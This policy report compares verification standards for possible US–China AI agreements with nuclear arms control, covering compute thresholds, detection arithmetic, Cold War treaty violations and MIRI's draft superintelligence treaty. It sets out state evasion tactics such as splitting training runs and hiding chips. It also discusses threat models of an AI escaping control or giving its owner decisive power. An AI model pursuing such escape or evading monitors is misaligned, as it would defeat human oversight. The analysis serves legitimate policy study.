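# Whether AI agreements need stricter verification than nuclear arms control

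## What a verification standard is, and what the dispute is about

In arms control, verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. It has never been perfect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties knowing that the other side might hide a few missiles. They could tolerate that risk because each could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, which strategists call an assured second strike. Researchers and officials now discuss agreements between states to limit advanced artificial intelligence. They disagree about how much undetected cheating such an agreement could survive, and therefore about whether the same tolerance would be safe.

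Some hold that a single hidden project could give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and they could not prevent or reverse it. They conclude that detection must be close to certain. Others hold that AI capability grows gradually and spreads quickly to others, so cheating would bring little lasting gain, and the standard of ordinary arms control, which tolerates some undetected violations, is enough. A third camp thinks superpower arsenals are the wrong comparison, and that limits on AI resemble the effort to stop new states from getting a first nuclear bomb.

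If the verification standard is too lax, a government may lose a great deal to a violation it had no real chance of detecting. But governments may never sign an agreement if the standard is too strict, because near-certainty requires inspections that neither side will allow.

### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

People often say "verification" when they mean monitoring or enforcement. Monitoring is gathering evidence through satellite photographs, electricity records, chip counts and inspections. Verification is the judgement a government makes from that evidence, and enforcement is how it responds. Suppose an American satellite photographs an unfamiliar building with a very large cooling plant. Taking the photograph is monitoring, concluding that the building houses a forbidden project is verification, and cutting off chip exports in response is enforcement.

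An agreement can fail at any of these points, and the remedies differ. Better sensors don't help a government that can already see a violation but has no way to respond to it. They also don't determine how much certainty is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, follows Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification in arguing that instruments' detection limits and measurable false alarm rates narrow the range of sensible standards, but that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

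### What there is to verify

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This computation is called a training run, and for the most advanced models it often lasts months and uses many thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" means both the chips and the calculations they perform. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement would require a developer to declare a run, open it to monitoring, or not carry it out.

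A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, four months. This rough estimate assumes that each chip achieves perhaps 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. With cooling and networking, the chips would draw something like 34 megawatts, roughly the demand of 28,000 American homes.

People who design agreements are drawn to compute because it is easier to observe than code or trained models, which are files that satellites cannot photograph. Daley calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event because it takes chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, which gives monitors a second place to look.

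A camera can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not what the chips are calculating. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military work in a single week. Compute is also only a proxy for capability, which is what the parties fear. Daley notes that better training methods can let a developer stay under a threshold and still reach the result the threshold was meant to prevent, and that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computation at the time of use, with no new training run.

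### An agreement to reason with

This report uses an agreement described by Daley as its running example. The United States and China each agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, and to let the other side monitor it. Daley doesn't specify the threshold, so we use the 10^26 FLOP from the arithmetic above as an illustration.

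In outline, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow extracts from those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the figures did not match, it would request managed access, a visit under rules that limit what the visitors may see. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. Other countries with relevant chips would also have to cooperate, though Daley leaves them out to keep the bargain simple.

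This agreement lets each side train models as large as it likes, provided it declares any training run above the threshold to the other side. Failing to declare such a run is a violation. Daley describes the agreement as a bargain to give each other warning, weaker than a limit on capability but still worth having if it spares both governments the harm of being surprised.

Daley argues that such a bargain makes sense only if both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leading country has little reason to warn its rival and may stay out of the bargain. Whether a lead would be decisive is very close to the question in dispute, so the example shows what monitors would have to do but cannot by itself show that a relaxed standard would be safe.

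### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing have no agreement of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither measure includes verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures, the kind of voluntary step that produced the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963.

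Even the incident channel needs preparation that neither country has finished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Daley's agreement would require far more of companies than reporting incidents.

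The September text promised a further exchange by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said beforehand that he expected the two countries to swap practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would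 monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

That last promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because there would be almost no evidence outside the room of whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of formal dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The dispute over verification standards therefore concerns agreements that nobody has drafted yet.

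### The four parts of a standard

A verification standard has four parts: the size of the violation that monitors must catch, the probability of catching it, how soon they must catch it, and how confident they must be in the finding. Public argument tends to focus on the probability, which means very little without the other three.

Suppose that one party to Daley's agreement secretly begins the four-month run described above. The other party would need two months to respond, whether by pressing for a halt, cutting off supplies or speeding up its own work, so a warning is useful only if it comes in the first two months. Two standards could each require a 90 per cent chance of detection, one within two months of the start of the run and the other within twelve.

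This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the chance of discovery is the same every month. If the standard gives a 90 per cent chance of discovery by a deadline of T months, the chance within t months is 1 − 0.1^(t/T). The chance of catching the run in time to respond is then 90 per cent under the two-month standard and 32 per cent under the twelve-month standard. The chance of discovering it before it ends is 99 per cent under the two-month standard and 54 per cent under the twelve-month one. Senators would hear the same 90 per cent figure for both drafts, though the twelve-month draft would leave the victim without useful warning about two times in three.

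The real curve would be less smooth, because monitors might spot the building or the chip purchases before the run began, or they might learn nothing until an insider talked. But timing would still matter. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

Size works in a similar way. If monitors can reliably catch only runs at least ten times the threshold, a careful violator will plan one at five times the threshold. It might also split the work among several sites, firms or countries, keeping each part below the threshold. The standard then needs a rule for adding the parts together, and monitors need to know which parts belong to the same run.

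Confidence is the part of a verification standard that outsiders most often forget. Suppose one of 500 large data centres hides an undeclared run, and a test flags a guilty site 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 2 per cent of the time. On average, the test will flag about ten innocent sites and 0.9 guilty ones, so a flagged site has only about an 8 per cent chance of being guilty. No government would abandon a treaty on those odds. It would want a closer look, which takes time and needs the other side's permission. Monitors can reduce false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious sites, but then they will miss more violations.

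### Why nobody can simply ask for the strictest standard

Negotiators faced this problem over nuclear testing in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some signals would stay ambiguous without on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Other differences remained, but Daley reads both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than as scientific findings. The talks for a comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

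The technical arguments of the time were real, which made them easy to use for political ends. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheating state and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as fatal, while supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds, where some objections will expose real defects and others will be attempts to block the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

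Every gain in assurance also creates a security risk for the country being inspected. To confirm that a cluster stayed below a threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips it holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. A rival could use the same information to work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites do military work. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

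In his account, fear of espionage leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access and renews the fear of espionage. Better analysis by AI does not clearly help, since the tools that find a hidden run can also extract more secrets from innocent data.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring channels would separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what information had left the site. Cryptographic methods might one day make it possible to verify how a chip's owner has used it without revealing the details, but Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether this would hold up against a determined state. Until someone demonstrates it, demanding near-certainty means demanding deep access to a rival's most valuable laboratories,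 and whoever does so needs a strong reason to think that ordinary tolerances are inadequate.

### The nuclear yardsticks

"Nuclear arms control" covers three kinds of agreement that pose quite different verification problems. Treaties such as START cap the arsenals of superpowers that already have thousands of weapons. Nonproliferation agreements aim to keep states without nuclear weapons from acquiring any, and international inspectors account for nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it. Test bans forbid nuclear explosions, which monitors look for mainly with seismographs and other remote sensors.

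American governments have generally judged verification by whether it would catch a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That test includes two of the four parts of a standard, the size of the violation and the time left to respond to it. For missiles, officials could attach rough numbers to "significant" because they knew what the weapons did and how many the other side already had, but there is no agreed number for an undeclared training run.

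## Why nuclear arms control could tolerate small violations

In nuclear arms control, officials could define a militarily significant violation as one that would change the likely outcome of a surprise attack. Once each superpower had thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones could not do that.

A government considering a surprise nuclear attack has to estimate how many of its enemy's weapons would survive and be used to retaliate. During the Cold War, both superpowers worked to keep that number high. They put missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find, buried others in concrete silos spaced so that one explosion could destroy only one silo, and kept bombers ready to take off at short notice.

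Each side also needed some idea of how much retaliation would be enough. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined enough as killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. His analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy about 76 per cent of the industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39 per cent but destroy only one more percentage point of industry, because the first 400 would already have destroyed the big industrial cities.

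A country that can already retaliate with more damage than any government would accept gains little from being able to inflict more. Extra warheads would help it attack only if they destroyed enemy weapons that would otherwise survive. So a hidden warhead's value depends on how much retaliation it would prevent, which takes only simple arithmetic to estimate.

### What 100 hidden warheads would buy

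New START, the last treaty to cap the two largest arsenals, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. Suppose both countries have deployed that many, and one has secretly deployed another 100. The other assumptions are illustrative, and most of them favour the cheat. The victim has no submarines at sea, the cheat knows where all the victim's launchers are, and each launcher holds a single warhead. Each attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target.

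Without the hidden warheads, the attacker can send one warhead at each launcher. Thirty per cent of the launchers survive, which leaves the victim 465 warheads to retaliate with. With the hidden warheads, the attacker can send a second one at 100 of the launchers, which cuts their chance of surviving from 30 to 9 per cent and leaves the victim 444 warheads. The attacker has emptied its arsenal and, for the expense and risk of cheating, faces only 21 fewer warheads.

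Each hidden warhead allows a second shot at a launcher. The first shot has a 30 per cent chance of having failed and the second has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, so a hidden warhead removes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 warheads from the retaliation on average. That figure is the same at any ceiling of 100 or more, but the retaliation is smaller when the ceiling is lower.

| Ceiling on each side | Victim's surviving warheads if nobody cheats | Victim's surviving warheads if the attacker hides 100 |
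|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 465 | 444 |
| 100 | 30 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | almost none |
| 0 | none, but neither side is armed | none, and only the cheat is armed |

At a ceiling of 100, the hidden stock still reduces the victim's retaliation by 21 warheads, but that is now 70 per cent of it and leaves nine. Nine surviving warheads might deter almost any government, though the victim would worry about whether they would all work. At a ceiling of 10, the attacker could send four warheads at each launcher, have a 92 per cent chance of destroying all ten, and keep 70 in reserve. At a ceiling of zero, the attacker would not need to fire anything, because it could threaten a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

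Submarines make high ceilings even safer. If 600 of the victim's 1,550 warheads were at sea and the attacker could not find them, all 600 would survive no matter how many warheads the attacker had hidden. Submarines help less at low ceilings. An American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, so an arsenal of 100 warheads might fit on one or two boats, and one of those might be in port.

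Some real arsenals would be easier to attack than the one in the example because their missiles carry several warheads each, and one hit on a silo destroys all the warheads on its missile. But a country that hid warheads would also need missiles to deliver them, and a missile is much harder to hide than a warhead.

Negotiators built some tolerance into the treaties. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, Cold War negotiators assigned each missile or bomber a default number of weapons based on the most it could carry, because neither side would readily have let inspectors count the weapons. New START let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles, but it set no limit on warheads in storage. The United States reported a total stockpile of 3,748 warheads in September 2023, more than twice the treaty's ceiling for deployed weapons. Governments that accepted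 about two thousand uncounted warheads in storage had little reason to insist on verification strict enough to find a hundred more.

An AI agreement could tolerate small violations only if extra hidden computing power gave a violator similarly little added advantage, and we can't determine that from the nuclear calculations.

### Why inspection has to improve as arsenals shrink

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, set out the general rule in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960). A deterrent force must be large enough to survive an attack that includes whatever missiles the other side may have hidden. The better the inspection, the fewer missiles a country can hide, and the smaller the other side's deterrent can safely be. Arms controllers came to call this relation Wiesner's curve, which shows the amount of inspection needed rising with the degree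 of disarmament.

Wiesner gave an example with 200 missiles on each side, all in hardened underground silos. An attacker whose missiles had a median miss distance of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side's force to 10. It would have to build 800 missiles beyond its allowance, which Wiesner thought inspectors could detect without very intensive effort.

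He also pointed out that inspectors only need a high chance of finding one or a few hidden missiles when a substantial number exist, which random searches can provide. Suppose inspectors have a 3 per cent chance of finding any particular hidden missile, independently of whether they find the others. If a country has hidden 100 missiles, the chance of finding at least one is 95 per cent. If it has hidden ten, the chance is 26 per cent. When permitted arsenals are large, only a large hidden force is dangerous, and inspectors will probably find some of it. When arsenals are very small, ten hidden missiles could be dangerous, and the same inspectors would probably find none of them.

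Wiesner worried more about existing stocks of nuclear material than about new production. He reported that estimates of past production based only on physical evidence would be uncertain by somewhere between 50 and 500 large weapons. The 100 hidden warheads in the example above fall within that range. He therefore wanted each side to keep a deterrent, initially of perhaps 100 to 400 large weapons, and to reduce it as the inspectors proved their ability.

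This approach could also get around a political deadlock. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy on their country while it was still armed, and Western governments feared that disarmament without inspectors would conceal a surprise attack. If each side could keep large forces at first, the first inspections could be modest. Wiesner also borrowed a proposal from the lawyer Louis Sohn, under which inspectors would at first search only part of each country. They would choose the areas unpredictably, and the share they could search would grow until it covered the whole territory.

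Too much inspection could even weaken the second strike. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory freely. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes documents showing that the United States already had the weapons for a disarming attack on the Soviet Union but lacked complete and accurate information about the targets. The flights might have reassured American leaders that the Soviet Union was not preparing an attack, while giving the US Air Force the locations it needed to carry out its own. A country with a small force that depends on concealment has good reason to refuse such access.

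The US government applied the same logic to biological weapons. SIPRI quotes a 1976 analysis in which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that how much verification an agreement needs depends on the risk from a violation. The agency conceded that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was difficult to verify, especially in closed societies. It still judged the treaty worthwhile because it doubted that biological weapons were useful and thought that possessing them would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers.

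The Soviet Union was then building a very large secret biological weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The programme never overturned the nuclear balance, so the agency was right about that. But Soviet leaders evidently found biological weapons more useful than American officials did. A lax standard depends on a correct estimate of what a violation would be worth, and the other side may estimate it differently.

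### Schelling's case against zero

The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling asked in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) why anyone should expect a world with no nuclear weapons to be safer than one with some. Several former US officials had recently called for abolition, and he thought its supporters had not worked through what would happen if a major war broke out or seemed likely.

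Schelling objected to treating possession of the bomb as a yes-or-no matter. Switzerland, he wrote, doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A former nuclear power would be in a similar position, because its scientists would still know how to make the weapons and it might still have the laboratories. The useful question would be how many weapons each government could build and how quickly. The United States took about five years to produce its first two, but he guessed that India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

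Nuclear material would be easy to hide. Schelling observed that the plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and thought only fear of a whistle-blower could put success at hiding it in doubt. He expected responsible governments to keep some for an emergency and to assume that others had done the same.

When war looked likely, each would therefore race to rearm before the others. The winner could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, or demand that they stop and admit inspectors. Each government would see this as self-defence. Schelling thought the rivals "might, just might" instead quickly agree to rebuild small deterrents under the inspection system that had policed their disarmament. He expected a "nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries kept their rearmament plans on a hair trigger.

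Critics reply that he made hiding a usable arsenal sound too easy. A government would need guards, engineers, tested designs, and aircraft or missiles to turn plutonium in a refrigerator into a weapon it could use quickly, and all of these create more chances for discovery. Governments that had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons would presumably also be on better terms than governments are today. Wiesner recorded a similar Soviet argument that other countries would notice a large secret build-up and respond before it was complete.

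These replies reduce the danger, but they don't remove the advantage of being first. Brookings (2012) therefore argued that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for how major powers could rearm after a violation. Wiesner had suggested storing surplus weapons in internationally supervised depots, where their owners could retrieve them if another country's hidden weapons appeared. Both ideas would let the victim recover quickly, which would reduce the cheater's head start and make it less important to detect every violation. Preventing a country from building its first bomb poses a related problem, though its rivals may still have arsenals.

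### Two violations and what they cost

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 protected each side's ability to retaliate by limiting defences against missiles. Because a good radar network could help a country build a forbidden national defence, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In mid-1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. It had already been under construction for several years.

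In January 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by building the radar. Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites. It let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site in September 1987, and in 1988 Washington said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the matter was settled. In September 1989, the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and the following month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar had violated the treaty.

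Six years passed between the radar's discovery and the Soviet admission, but the radar never went into operation. Even a finished radar could not have stopped an American retaliation without many more interceptor missiles, which would have been visible and taken years to deploy. The United States could therefore safely spend the six years arguing. The Soviet Union lost the money it had spent and a good deal of credibility, but the ABM Treaty survived and the two countries signed START in 1991.

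The second case ended with the loss of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so each side had to rely on its own intelligence. According to US officials, Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. The United States raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, but by early 2017 American officials said Russia had deployed the missile.

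Russia denied the violation throughout and claimed the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. NATO foreign ministers supported the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the missile at his country.

The 9M729 did not threaten America's ability to retaliate, because it could not reach American missile fields or find submarines at sea. Russia could already strike Europe with missiles launched from aircraft and ships. The violation was tolerable by the test of military significance between the superpowers, but it was serious for the European countries within range, and Washington could not persuade Moscow to reverse it. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*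 describes effective response as probably the weakest part of verification regimes. The United States had years of warning about both the missile and the radar, but it got only the radar removed. Faster discovery would have helped little in either case without a better way to make the other government stop.

### If weapons stopped surviving

The tolerance in these cases depended on weapons surviving an attack, and improvements in technology could change that without anyone breaking a treaty. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that states are losing their ability to hide and protect their nuclear forces. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Of the two traditional protections, they say, more accurate weapons have weakened hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing has weakened concealment.

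Wiesner had warned in Daedalus that estimates of how many silos would survive were very sensitive to missile accuracy. In one of his examples, a missile had to land within half a mile of a silo to destroy it, and half of all shots landed within that distance. One missile therefore had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and four together had about a 94 per cent chance. Under the usual model of scattered shots, the chance that a missile fails is 0.5^((R/m)²), where R is the distance within which it must land and m is the median miss distance. Halving the median miss distance raises one missile's chance of success from 50 to about 94 per cent, the same as that of four less accurate missiles.

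In the earlier example, better accuracy has a much larger effect than cheating. If attacking warheads succeed 94 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent, an attack by 1,550 warheads on 1,550 launchers leaves about 93 survivors instead of 465, which removes more than 370 warheads from the retaliation. Adding 100 hidden warheads to the attack reduces the survivors to about 87, which removes only about six more. Perfect verification of the treaty would not have reduced the victim's exposure to the improvement in accuracy.

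Lieber and Press's case for a new counterforce era depends heavily on whether an attacker can find the victim's submarines, because accuracy doesn't help against a submarine whose position is unknown. If 600 of the victim's 1,550 warheads in the example were safely at sea and the other 950 were on land, about 620 would survive the more accurate attack, nearly all of them on submarines.

 

In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Their objection concerns the American fleet, and countries that keep few or no submarines at sea have less protection. AI might also make submarines easier to find, though that is a separate question.

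Some strategists think that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes their view that a small probability of retaliation can be enough, since no leader would risk a capital city on a disarming strike going perfectly. Lieber and Press, however, regard deterrence as neither automatic nor permanent, and recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. If they are right, small violations matter more than they did in the Cold War, particularly for countries with small land-based forces.

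### After New START

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

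The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Trump said that day that he wanted experts to work on a new and modernised treaty instead of extending the old one. The following week the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

Without inspections, each side has to depend on national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other intelligence that don't require the other country's cooperation. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and both countries have stored warheads they could add to their missiles. Adding 100 would matter as little as it did under the treaty. Doubling the deployed force to 3,100 would cut the victim's surviving warheads in the original land-only example from 465 to about 140, and the victim would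 then depend far more on its submarines.

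## The case for near-certain detection

Under a treaty like New START, a few hidden warheads would not have changed the outcome of a war. People who want much stricter verification for AI think that a single hidden project could. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI could give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, or it could escape its makers' control and harm everyone.
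2. One training run may be enough to produce such an AI.
3. Once the AI exists, its owner can copy it, and nobody can reverse its creation.
4. A single violation that monitors miss could therefore be final.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If a decisive AI required ten large runs over several years, monitors who missed one would have nine more chances. If governments could recall a dangerous model after it appeared, late detection would be enough.

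Recalling a trained model looks close to impossible, because it is a file that its owner can store anywhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models, and Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could now stop people from using them.

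The claim that one run may be enough is less certain. Developers usually reach a new level of ability through many experiments, and a covert project would have to repeat that work or steal the results. But a government whose laboratories already knew the methods from permitted research might need to hide only the last step. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so a developer might also cross the line by accident.

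### How a lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), named for AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thought the leading project's chance of a decisive advantage would depend largely on how its lead over the next project compared with the time AI took to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

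In past technology races, the runner-up was often a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months would finish before its rivals began, but if that took decades, rivals would probably catch up.

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom thought that human governments might hold back from using such a lead because of the drawbacks, uncertainty or internal disagreement. He expected a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals to have fewer of these reasons to hold back.

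Carl Shulman had already connected the idea to treaties in a conference paper, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009). An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. Shulman argued that the prospect of one could push states into a dangerous race, but that the shared danger would also give them an unusually strong reason to agree on limits.

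*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and sets out what that would require. Military capability would have to jump extremely fast, because rivals who saw a gradual rise coming could build their own system, steal the leader's work or attack the project before it finished. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A model that was only a year ahead of its competitors at writing software would not meet these requirements.

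### Fear of a rival and fear of the AI

Some people who accept the argument mainly fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects its owners to have complete dominance over everyone else and wants the United States to be first. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly fear the AI itself. They define superintelligence for treaty purposes as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

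Bostrom and Shulman wrote about both dangers, though most of Bostrom's book concerns the AI itself. Katzke and Futerman also discuss both, and add that even if a superintelligence is under firm control, the few people who control it could use it to seize power at home.

A government that fears losing to a rival needs to watch the few countries that could win, and can largely ignore projects that are years behind. If it discovers cheating early enough, it could respond by speeding up its own work. Its monitors therefore need to catch violations large enough to give a rival a lead that the government could not close.

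A government that fears the AI itself has to watch everyone, including its allies and its own companies. Speeding up its own work would not help, because building a second uncontrollable AI is no defence against the first. Monitors would have to find any project before it produced a dangerous system. Countries that are years behind would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years.

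This is why Scher and colleagues consider the nuclear nonproliferation treaty too weak a model. They note that people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. Four failures in half a century can still count as partial success in nuclear arms control, but Scher and colleagues believe a superintelligence breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

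### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, a non-profit research organisation in California, published the draft in November 2025. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits are far below the 10^26 FLOP used to illustrate Daley's agreement.

| Limit in the draft | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this |
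| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report larger runs in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep larger clusters in declared, monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues set the limits low mainly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also want to allow for better training methods, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a 10^24 training run a year from now would match a 3 × 10^24 run today, which is roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025.

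Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make any fixed threshold obsolete, so the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

The limit on clusters was set partly for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. By the authors' estimate, that many chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed just under the limit could therefore do small experiments, but a forbidden run would be impractical.

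The draft's articles give each side several ways to look for violations but do not set a required probability of detection. Inspectors would work inside declared data centres, each government would continue its own spying, and whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

But these surprise inspections need the consent of every member of the coalition's executive council, which at first would be just the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would probably take the veto as a sign of guilt, but it would still not know what was inside the building.

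Some critics of the draft predicted that China would sign it and then start a secret project. MIRI's reply, in a follow-up post, relies on both verification and enforcement. The author expects governments to find the vast majority of existing chips and almost all new ones, because so few companies can make them. Governments could also track the researchers a secret project would need. The author guesses that without the top 500, progress in training methods would slow to perhaps a third of its present rate.

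The author still expects some chips to escape monitoring, and guesses the number at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The author thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern, but admits this is hard to predict, and notes that hidden chips would gradually wear out.

Even the low end of that range is a lot of computing power compared with the draft's limits. At the speed assumed earlier for Daley's agreement, 10,000 networked H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months. A government with that many hidden chips could break the ban many times over. MIRI's plan would then depend on the margin between 10^24 FLOP and a dangerous amount, on the research restrictions, and on the government's fear of being caught.

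MIRI expects this fear to be considerable. The author thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would be willing to destroy another country's data centres if sanctions and sabotage failed. The author calls the result "verification at gunpoint", in which a country that could not prove its restraint would face attack. The suspect would have to show that no violation had taken place, which is much harder than showing that one had, as the accuser usually must in ordinary arms control.

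### How much detection would deter a cheat

Suppose a government would gain G from a violation that nobody detects, and would lose S if others detect it in time to deny it the gain. Let d be the probability of detection in time. If keeping the agreement is worth zero and the government simply weighs the averages, it cheats when

(1 − d)G > dS.

The two sides are equal when G = d(G + S), so the break-even probability is d = G/(G + S). Only a higher probability deters the government.

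| Gain from success | Detection probability needed | Chance of escape that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the penalty | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the penalty | 91% | 9% |
| 100 times the penalty | 99% | 1% |

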